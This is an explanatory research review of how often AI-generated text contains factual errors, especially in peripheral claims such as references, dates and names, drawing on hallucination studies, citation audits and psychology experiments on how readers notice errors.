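### Longer answers and later claims

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, changing nothing else in the request. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

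The extra material in the 500-word biographies was less accurate than the 90.5% average for their full text. If these biographies contain five times as many facts as the 100-word ones, and their first 100 words match the short versions' precision of 94.5%, the other 400 words have a precision of (5 × 90.5 − 94.5) ÷ 4 = 89.5%. Their error rate would then be 10.5%, nearly twice the short versions' 5.5%.

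Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Earlier errors cause later ones.** They changed a correct first sentence to a false one and let the model continue. The precision of everything after that sentence barely moved, from 90.8% to 91.2%.
- **Long texts are harder to keep accurate.** They asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after an opening section of varying length. Its precision stayed close to 92.5% however long the opening was.
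- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each part had 400 words and 88.3% when each had 200.

Only the third experiment showed a clear effect on the text that followed. That result fits the idea that a model first states the facts it has learned best, then adds details it has learned less well. Those later details are often less important too, but Zhao and colleagues didn't label claims by importance, so their results don't show that peripheral claims are less accurate at a given length. They do suggest that asking for a longer text adds less reliable claims.

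A model can also get a fact wrong in a long answer even though it gets the same fact right when asked about it separately. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small open models on 3,000 factual questions, five on each of 600 topics. Each model answered every question separately, then answered the five questions on a topic together in one response. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. A study of peripheral claims needs this kind of matched comparison, because the fact stays the same and only its setting changes.

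Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, perhaps partly because later questions tended to ask for more obscure details. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be right after a run of right answers and wrong after a run of wrong ones. They describe this as momentum, but it could also reflect the mix of topics, half of which came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. An obscure topic would produce a run of errors even if no error affected the next. The experiment with the false first sentence is better evidence of whether early errors cause later ones, and it found almost no lasting effect, though in a larger model.

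Position also matters in summaries, where the model is given the source text. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided AI-written summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported the claims in each part, from 0 to 1. In long summaries of the study's longest Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also generally declined, but Mistral 7B, the fourth model tested, often scored lowest near the beginning.

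Summaries usually put the main points first, but that doesn't fully explain the decline towards the end. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries with people's summaries of news articles. The human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while Llama's kept getting worse. Splitting the source into chunks, summarising each one and merging the results shrank the gap between the last part and the average of the others from 10.3 points to 2.0. These are small, older models, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current ones.

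### What goes wrong in AI medical notes

*One note in three* gives a detailed picture of the errors in AI text that people actually use. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes from the same 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified error. The 618 verified findings fell into these groups:

| Kind of error | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | 207 | 33.5% |
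| Added content | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% |
| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% |

Several searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

Many of the errors are invented specifics. In 93 findings, the scribes invented part of a patient's identity, such as a name or sex that the recording didn't make clear. One note named the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. In another 44 findings, the scribes turned a vague time into a calendar date, such as "yesterday" into 9 August 2026. The scribes had no patient records, and a system with access to them might avoid some of these mistakes. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

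The severity grades make peripheral errors look rarer than they are, because the process removed most trivial errors before anyone graded severity. Of 617 graded findings, 476 were critical, 140 were supporting and only one was peripheral, meaning that it had no plausible consequence. The AI model that searched for errors had first proposed 13,678 candidates and kept only the 5,898 it considered important enough. A panel of two AI models, one of which had also done the searching, then rejected about nine in ten of those, with a third model to break ties.

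As with doses and omissions, the panel upheld other kinds of suspected error more often when they were easy to check. It upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 20.7% of the suspected attributions to the wrong person, but only 5.2% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities written up as done or definite.

Part of this pattern comes from the instructions, which told the panel to reject a finding for any defensible reason. *One note in three* reports a second review of 1,295 candidates, in which one of the panel's models applied a more lenient standard, asking whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected. The share upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. For text under the wrong heading, the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of the sampled candidates, compared with 4.3% for the strict panel.

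A study that counts only errors it can firmly prove will tend to overstate how error-prone peripheral claims are compared with central ones. Peripheral claims are often names, dates and numbers, which a checker can show to be wrong, while central claims are often diagnoses, recommendations or interpretations, which are harder to refute. The census also doesn't count how many names, doses and dates the scribes got right, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for each type.

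### How human errors compare

People make peripheral errors too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023.

| What the newspaper corrected | Corrections |
|---|---|
| A name, place, organisation or job title | 57 |
| A related, opposite or otherwise wrong word | 41 |
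| A whole phrase | 30 |
| A number of the right length but the wrong value | 29 |
| A date | 24 |
| A Japanese character with the same sound as the right one | 23 |
| A number with too many or too few digits | 15 |
| A unit or period, such as barrels for gallons | 11 |
| Grammar | 4 |

Iwamoto and colleagues then applied the same categories to 620 false AI answers from two test collections. Wrong characters, numbers of the wrong length and wrong units made up 49 of the 234 human errors, or 21%, but only one of the AI errors. The AI models usually replaced a number with another of the same length, or a person with another of the same kind, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another.

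An editor may question a human slip from 20,000 tons to 2 tons because it looks absurd, whereas an AI's mention of the wrong former prime minister still fits the sentence. This suggests that AI errors may be harder to notice, though the evidence isn't strong. In one of the two collections, researchers deliberately induced the false answers. Newspaper corrections also include only the errors that somebody noticed and the paper chose to correct, so implausible errors may be overrepresented.

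Neither the corrections nor the false answers show how often people and AI models make errors. For medical notes, *One note in three* cites a scribe vendor's comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. The vendor was evaluating its own product, but the physicians' 20% rate suggests that we shouldn't judge AI text against a standard of zero errors.

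### Error rates in newer models

AI companies now publish error rates per claim, and OpenAI has also reported major errors separately. The first three columns of figures below come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
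|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

These figures give a minimum for the share of wrong claims that were major. gpt-5-thinking made about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, and about five of those answers contained a major one. At least 14% of its wrong claims were therefore major. The minimum for GPT-4o is about 20%. The true shares could be much higher, because one answer can contain several major errors.

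A major error can be in a peripheral claim, as with the objection deadline in the bridge briefing. The chart only counts the correct claims, and an evaluator would also have to label them by importance to find out whether minor claims are wrong more often than major ones.

Rates from different reports are hard to compare. Aigazine, a news site, reports later OpenAI figures in which GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. The rate per claim is much lower than in the earlier chart, but the rate per answer is higher. For the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking, Aigazine reports rates of 0.8% per claim and 5.8% per answer.

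Adding claims can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*. But its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because the newer model included more facts, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Cutting the error rate by 23% while adding three claims leaves that chance at 40%.

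OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower factual error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI measured both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error, but didn't break the errors down by importance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in everyday use, because it selected conversations where models had already failed. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably underrepresents errors in claims that readers tend to skip.

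## References as a test case

Checking most peripheral claims takes judgement, so studies of them tend to be small or to rely on an AI model's verdicts. References are easier to check because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and software can look up its title in public databases. Researchers have therefore checked millions of references in real, peer-reviewed papers. As with other peripheral claims, many readers skip references, and a conclusion often stands without any particular one.

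### Three ways a reference can be wrong

The Mill Lane briefing cites Harmon and Lyle (2009) for a history of steel bridges. If no such work exists, the reference is invented. If the work exists but came out in 2006, or its second author is called Lisle, the reference is garbled. If Harmon and Lyle published a book in 2009, but on timber bridges, the reference is real but doesn't support the claim. Looking up the title exposes an invented reference and some garbled ones, but somebody has to open the source to find one that doesn't support the claim.

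There is no sharp line between invented and garbled references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had identified as invented. All came from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged that 66 were entirely made up and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors credited with a paper they didn't write. Another four gave a working identifier that led to a different paper. Ansari did all the sorting alone, and other researchers classify references differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, including some where the title was real but every author was wrong, which an audit that looks up only titles would miss.

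An invented or garbled reference doesn't prove that an AI model wrote it. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one machine-learning paper was cited under the same wrong title in 16 other papers. The likely source was the "cite" button on a website that hosts the paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a nonexistent paper with its own Google Scholar entry, which an author could cite in good faith.

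### How many references do not exist

These ordinary mistakes also produce untraceable references, so blaming AI for all of them would overstate how many it caused. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used older papers as a baseline in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who tested answer length.) They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Three of their four archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

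Their software searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. An AI model then removed entries that weren't academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar found some of the rest. The references still unmatched after that included real but obscure works. However, the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as the normal failure rate and attributed only the increase to AI:

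**estimated invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before AI writing tools**

Suppose the software fails to match 50 of every 10,000 references from 2022 and 90 of every 10,000 from 2025 (made-up figures). Subtracting the first rate from the second gives an estimate of 40 invented references per 10,000, but it doesn't show which of the 90 are invented. Zhao and colleagues used a regression to do this subtraction.

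| Archive | Papers | References | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in share of papers with at least half unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
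| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The figure is less exact than it looks. They assumed that the trend up to August continued until December, and most of the total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of recent papers. The estimate is also probably too low, because the method counts only titles that don't exist.

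The last two columns of the table show that a few very careless authors can't account for most of the increase. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose about 35 times as much as the share with mostly unmatched references. A typical affected paper has one or two bad references among many good ones, so a reviewer who checks only a few will usually miss them. Sakai and colleagues found a median of 39 references per paper at language-technology conferences. If one of 39 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has about a 13% chance of finding it.

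AI is probably the main cause of the increase. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with such signs. These are only correlations, but the timing of the increase also fits this explanation.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found a far lower rate in a second large audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. That is about one in 24,000, compared with the table's estimate of 0.27%, or about one in 370.

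Part of the gap comes from the dates, because Topaz's team included papers from 2023, when invented references were rarer. More of it probably comes from which references the team checked. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the team checked only those with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so many invented references may have been among those excluded. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were invented, but not how many invented ones the system missed.

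It also matters whether a figure refers to papers or to references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one invented reference, which rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The "12-fold" increase in news reports is for the invented references themselves. Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, though the levels they report are far apart.

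### How invented references get through review

Zhao and colleagues also followed invented references through two kinds of screening. The first was arXiv's moderation, which decides whether a manuscript may appear on the site. They estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submitted manuscripts passed moderation. The other 21.2% were in manuscripts that moderators rejected, but this isn't a detection rate for references, because moderators don't systematically check reference lists and may have rejected the manuscripts for unrelated reasons.

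In the second test, Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Authors, reviewers and editors had removed about 15%, some of them probably only because an author cut the surrounding paragraph, so the detection rate during journal review may have been below 15%. It could also have been higher, because the comparison leaves out preprints that never reached a journal, including any that reviewers rejected because of their references, and because some of the unmatched references may have been real works that nobody had a reason to remove.

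Published errors tend to go uncorrected. The University of Eastern Finland reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the articles in which Topaz's team found invented references.

Xu and colleagues studied both published papers and the people who review them. They used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Of these, 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites, and 739 were faulty (603 untraceable and 136 garbled).

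The faulty references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. The share before AI writing tools were common was already more than half the 2025 figure, which is why a baseline is important.

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers to find out why such references get through. They posted a link on social media and emailed 300 randomly chosen authors and committee members. They received 97 responses and excluded three with contradictory answers. Among the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they don't thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

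With only thirty respondents, the true share could plausibly be between about 59% and 88%, even if they were a random sample. They also chose to take part, and people worried about fake references may have been more likely to answer. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real share of reviewers who skip the references could be higher. The survey supports the claim that many reviewers in these fields don't check references closely, but the exact percentage is too uncertain to rely on much.

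Some of the invented references at NeurIPS were easy to spot. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited "John Smith and Jane Doe". Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. A plausible error can fool someone who reads it, but "Firstname Lastname" is hard to mistake for a person's name, so the reviewers probably didn't read that line.

Reviewers may have had good reason not to spend their time checking references. Sakai and colleagues found at least one invented reference in 295 of 17,842 language-technology papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They argue that conferences accepted these papers for their substantive contributions and shouldn't penalise the authors afterwards. If they are right about why the papers were accepted, the invented references were mostly peripheral. But Sakai and colleagues didn't test whether each paper's argument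 would hold without them.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Authors misrepresented their sources long before AI models did. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical papers with the works cited for them. It estimates that 16.9% of the statements were inaccurate and that 8.0% contained a major error, which usually means that the source didn't support the statement at all. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

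*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier meta-analysis by the same two researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%, with 11.9% major errors. It mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references. But authors often cite the same reference more than once, so one reference can produce several errors. The 2025 analysis divides by the number of times authors cite a source, and on that basis the earlier studies give 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, which also counts this way, reports 14.5%. The recent figures are lower because the denominator is better, not because authors have become more careful.

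Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of failure for AI models in *HALLUHARD*. They asked models research questions based on published papers, half of them obscure, and followed each question with two more. They told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. An AI judge then opened the sources and checked whether each reference was correct and whether it supported the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on a test called SimpleQA and said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says that the test's answers should not change over time.

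The last column below is calculated by subtracting the reference failures from the share of claims that failed either check.

| Model | Reference invented or garbled | Reference correct, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no web search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

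Web search removed most of the invented and garbled references. It also halved the share of claims whose source was real but didn't support them for Claude Opus 4.5, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search on, unsupportive references outnumbered invented and garbled ones by about three to one for Claude Opus 4.5 and seven to one for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so an evaluator who only looks up titles would miss most of the faulty references.

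These rates are well above the 16.9% for medical authors, but the comparison is unfair to the models. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and tested unedited answers, while the medical papers had been through revision and peer review. The AI judge was also imperfect. In a sample of about 120 claims, its verdicts matched those of human annotators for 97% of the references but only 88% of the content. Newer models have since replaced the two tested, and their rates may be lower.

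An October 2025 report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG on how large organisations use AI agents shows how the different kinds of error can occur together. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says that KPMG withdrew it after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that its descriptions of their AI systems were wrong. GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated. GPTZero also flagged loose sourcing, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* suggests that careless use of AI search may have been the root cause.

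A report on how organisations use AI depends on its case studies, and a reader might have bought KPMG's advice because of the false ones. The bad citations were a warning about these case studies, and anyone who had followed a few of them could have found the problem. The report still stayed up for about eight months. This one case can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that errors in references and in the main text can share a cause.

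### How well references represent other peripheral claims

References are unusual in ways that affect both the error rate and the detection rate. They consist of names, titles, years and page numbers, which are arbitrary details that models tend to get wrong when they are rare. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to list references in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. The valid titles that came up most often across runs were famous ones, which fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that models make fewer errors on facts that recur in their training text. Much of the background in a typical text is more familiar than a reference to an obscure paper, so these rates probably overstate how often a model gets background wrong.

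References are also much easier to check than most background claims, since software could look up every one before a reviewer sees the paper. If reviewers miss errors even in references, they may do worse on historical dates or unsourced statistics. But they may also do better on these, because a reviewer who ignores the reference list as a formality may still notice a wrong date in the middle of a paragraph.

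Not all references are peripheral. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study by Baethge in which 21% of inaccurate statements about sources were rated highly important for the paper's message, 74% intermediate and only 5% negligible. Some of these errors would count as central under the dependency test. The percentages don't show whether central statements are wrong more or less often than others, because Baethge and Jergas don't give the importance of the accurate statements. If 21% of those were also highly important, highly important statements would be wrong as often as the rest.

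The survival figures support the detection hypothesis more than the error-rate hypothesis. If an invented reference stays in a paper from preprint to publication, every reader has missed it, so reviewers miss many of these errors. But none of these audits measured whether reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in the main text. The error rate is even less certain, because although the estimated share of invented references was below 2% in all four archives, nobody has checked whether the same papers' main claims are wrong more or less often.

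The low percentages also include papers whose authors used no AI. If AI tools had supplied a fifth of the references on arXiv, for example, an overall rate of 0.39% invented references would mean that about 2% of the AI-supplied ones were invented. Nobody knows the actual fraction, so the audits can't give an error rate for AI-suggested references.

No published study seems to have sorted invented references by the section of the paper they appear in. The audits break their results down only by archive, field, conference or journal. Invented references would be better evidence about background claims if they were mostly in introductions and surveys of earlier work than if they were in methods sections, where a reference may justify the whole procedure.

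Such a study could use the arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues collected. About 61% of them came with source files, in which commands mark each citation. A researcher could calculate the share of references in each section that are unmatched, then subtract the share for the same section before 2023. Section headings are only a rough guide to importance, because a paper's introduction may contain the premise that justifies the research. The researcher would also need to apply the dependency test to a sample of the claims that the invented references were meant to support.

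## How human readers divide their attention

Published papers can't easily show whether reviewers overlook an error because it is peripheral, since an invented reference and a wrong conclusion differ in kind as well as in prominence. In a fairer test, researchers present the same false fact to some readers as the main point and to others as an aside, then count how often each group notices it. Psychologists ran this test on single sentences in the 1980s.

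### The same false fact in two clauses

In *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, Baker and Wagner (1987) took pairs of facts that nearly all students know and changed a word to make one fact in each pair false. They then joined each pair into a sentence in two ways. In one version, the false fact is the main statement: "Hieroglyphics, which is a kind of picture writing, is usually associated with the Russians." The other version puts the false fact in the "which" clause and makes the true fact the main statement.

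In the first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 sentences and had ten seconds to call each one true or false. Each student heard 18 sentences with a false fact in the main clause and 18 with one in the subordinate clause. On average, they caught 16.00 of the main-clause errors (89%) and 14.59 of the subordinate-clause errors (81%).

In the second experiment, 63 students read 20 short paragraphs at their own pace and underlined anything they thought was false. One group read sentences like the one above. The other group read the same facts in two main clauses joined by "and".

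| Sentence type | False fact comes first | False fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| One clause subordinate to the other | 69% caught (subordinate clause) | 80% caught (main clause) |
| Two equal clauses joined by "and" | 78% caught | 79% caught |

The second group controlled for position. The subordinate clause always came before the end of the main clause, so listeners in the first experiment might have forgotten it by the time they answered. This was already unlikely, because hearing a sentence and answering rarely took more than seven seconds, and a separate group could repeat every sentence word for word. Readers in the second experiment could also look back. If position alone had caused the gap, it should have appeared in the "and" sentences too, but the two rates were almost equal there.

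Readers could also miss an error because they didn't know the correct fact, so they took a multiple-choice quiz afterwards. Baker and Wagner excluded the missed errors for which a reader didn't know the truth. For example, a reader who underlined five of seven false facts, and knew the truth about only one of the other two, scored 5 out of 6 (83%) instead of 5 out of 7 (71%). The percentages in the table include this correction.

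The quiz also asked readers which answer the paragraph had given, whether or not it was true. They picked that answer from three options about 90% of the time, whether the false fact had been in a main or a subordinate clause. They had therefore taken in the false facts in the subordinate clauses without objecting to them. Baker and Wagner concede that a harder memory test might have shown a difference between the two kinds of clause.

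### How large the effect is

A gap of 8 to 11 percentage points is moderate. In the second experiment, readers missed 31% of the errors in subordinate clauses and 20% of those in main clauses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to miss an error in a subordinate clause. With the invented rates in the earlier 100-claim example, the reviewer was 3.5 times as likely to miss a peripheral error as a central one. If that reviewer caught 80% of central errors and 69% of peripheral ones, they would miss 0.4 central errors and about 1.2 peripheral ones, instead of 0.4 and 2.8. The larger number of false claims in the periphery would then matter more than the reviewer's uneven attention.

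The students also knew that they were looking for errors, and ordinary readers usually don't. In an earlier study by Baker, which the 1987 paper describes, students read a passage that mentioned Ronald Reagan's time "as governor of Montana". Most of them knew that he had been governor of California. Only 24% noticed a problem when told to underline anything hard to understand, compared with 51% when warned that some facts would conflict with what they knew.

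Baker and Wagner expected the gap between clauses to be larger in normal reading but didn't test this. It could also be smaller in percentage points, because if readers catch very few errors anywhere, the rates for different clauses can't differ by much.

These results can't be applied directly to whole documents, because a claim's grammatical rank is a poor guide to its importance. If grammar guides attention in the compact Mill Lane briefing as it did in the experiments, readers would be more likely to catch a mistake about the film chase, which has its own sentence, than one about the costs.

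A 1982 experiment by Baker and Anderson comes closer to the distinction between central and peripheral claims. They planted contradictions in paragraphs and classed each one by whether it involved a main idea or a detail. Readers noticed more of the contradictions that involved main ideas. Readers could detect the contradictions from the text alone, so this result doesn't depend on what they already knew.

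Wording that takes a claim for granted can also discourage scrutiny. Baker and Wagner describe an experiment by Loftus and Zanni, who showed people a film of a car accident and then asked about a broken headlight that wasn't in it. People asked "Did you see the broken headlight?" were more likely to say yes than those asked about "a broken headlight". Background claims often take this form, as when a sentence about something else mentions "the bridge's 1913 opening" and so presupposes the date.

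### Errors that fit the sentence

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981 with four such questions. Their students answered as if the question were sound 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the right names and had been warned that some questions would be faulty.

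According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), the usual explanation is that people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember. Moses is a biblical figure and the rest of the question matches the story, so the match seems good enough. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, nobody missed the error. How likely readers are to miss an error therefore depends on how well it fits its surroundings as well as on where it is.

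AI errors tend to fit their context. Naming the wrong former Japanese prime minister, as in the AI answers described earlier, is much more like replacing Noah with Moses than with Nixon.

Erickson and Mattson also tested whether people missed the name because the question focused on the number of animals. They moved the name to the start of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark", and asked whether it was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%, but because it didn't fall to zero, they concluded that focus wasn't the explanation.

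Baker and Wagner disagreed, because people often treat the beginning of a sentence as already known and the end as new, so the students may have been checking the number even in the statement. Speckmann and Unkelbach describe the change as moving the focus onto the name. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because the form of the answer changed along with the wording. People asked "how many" look for a number, but having to answer "true" or "false" makes them judge accuracy. The fall from 52.3% to 26.5% is therefore an unreliable measure of the effect of focus, though Speckmann and Unkelbach cite later work in which focus did affect the illusion.

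Financial incentives make little difference. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 315 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always offered "can't say" as an option. One group got a flat payment. The others also gained or lost 15 or 30 cents for each answer, so the best-paid group could earn up to €12 extra. Out of 20 faulty questions, the flat-payment group gave the ordinary answer to 9.58, the 15-cent group to 8.93 and the 30-cent group to 8.05, which is 16% fewer than the flat-payment group.

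Lack of knowledge wasn't the main cause either. In another of their experiments, with 200 Americans online, leaving out the questions where people didn't know the correct name reduced the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

The payments gave the students a reason to be careful without telling them which word to examine. Asking reviewers to be more careful may also have limited effects. Expertise helps more directly, since people fall for the illusion less often in subjects they know well. They also fall for it less often when the text is harder to process. AI prose is usually smooth, which might make its errors easier to miss, but none of these experiments used AI text.

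### When background gets more scrutiny

Glenberg and colleagues (1982), whose study Baker and Wagner discuss, found the opposite pattern. They gave people passages in which two neighbouring sentences contradicted each other. The second sentence presented its claim either as something the reader already knew or as new information. Readers were less likely to report the contradiction when the claim was presented as new, although new information is supposed to get more attention.

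The difference came from how the second sentence referred to the first. One passage described political opinion as fluctuating and then mentioned stability. When the wording was "this stability", readers looked back to find out which stability was meant and found the fluctuations instead. The other version presented stability as new information, so readers had no reason to look back.

Baker and Wagner therefore think the two results are compatible. Their readers had to compare a claim with what they knew about the world, while Glenberg's readers had to compare two parts of a text. The explanation is reasonable, but Baker and Wagner offered it after the fact, whereas Glenberg and colleagues had predicted their result from a theory of how people connect sentences.

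If it is right, some peripheral claims may be easier to miss than others. Suppose the bridge briefing says that a repair would last 10 years and later mentions "this 40-year repair". A reader who looks back to see which repair it means may notice the contradiction. If the briefing gives a wrong opening year and mentions it only once, the reader has no second figure to compare it with.

### Footnotes in company accounts

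Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so evidence from professional checkers would be valuable. Auditing offers a natural comparison, because a company can report the same amount either in its main accounts (recognition) or in a footnote (disclosure).

*Recognition v. Disclosure, Auditor Tolerance for Misstatement, and the Reliability of Stock-Compensation* (Libby, Nelson and Hunton, 2006) is directly relevant, but the journal retracted it in 2015, so its results are not evidence. Its abstract describes an experiment in which audit partners spent more time deciding about misstatements in the accounts than about equivalent ones in the footnotes, and demanded larger corrections to those in the accounts.

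Hunton had gathered the data. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reports that an investigation at Hunton's university, Bentley, concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in two other papers. Libby and Nelson then decided that they couldn't confirm the data in the auditing study and asked the journal to withdraw the study. Other papers had cited it 48 times by then.

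The three types of faulty reference in the previous section don't include citing a retracted paper like this one. The paper exists, its authors and title are easy to get right, and its abstract supports the claim a writer would cite it for, so a checker would catch the problem only by looking for a retraction notice.

Even with sound data, the experiment would have measured how much an error matters to reviewers who already know about it, rather than how often they find errors. According to the abstract, the partners knew about the misstatements and let more of them stand in the footnotes because they considered footnotes less important.

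In *The Impact of Recognition Versus Disclosure on Financial Information*, Clor-Proell and Maines (2014) asked corporate controllers and chief financial officers, who prepare company accounts, to report a contingent liability, a debt that a company may or may not have to pay, such as damages in a lawsuit. Those at public companies put more thought into the amount, and biased it less in the company's favour, when it would appear in the accounts than in a footnote.

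This suggests that human writers take less care over figures they expect to be less prominent. For a checker, it bears on how often errors occur, not how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers also look less closely at footnotes, the two effects would add up, but there is no sound auditing evidence here that reviewers do so.

### What people say they check in AI output

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. In one question, they asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% described checking rarely or never. A quarter of respondents mentioned comparing the results with other sources, such as websites or a search engine.

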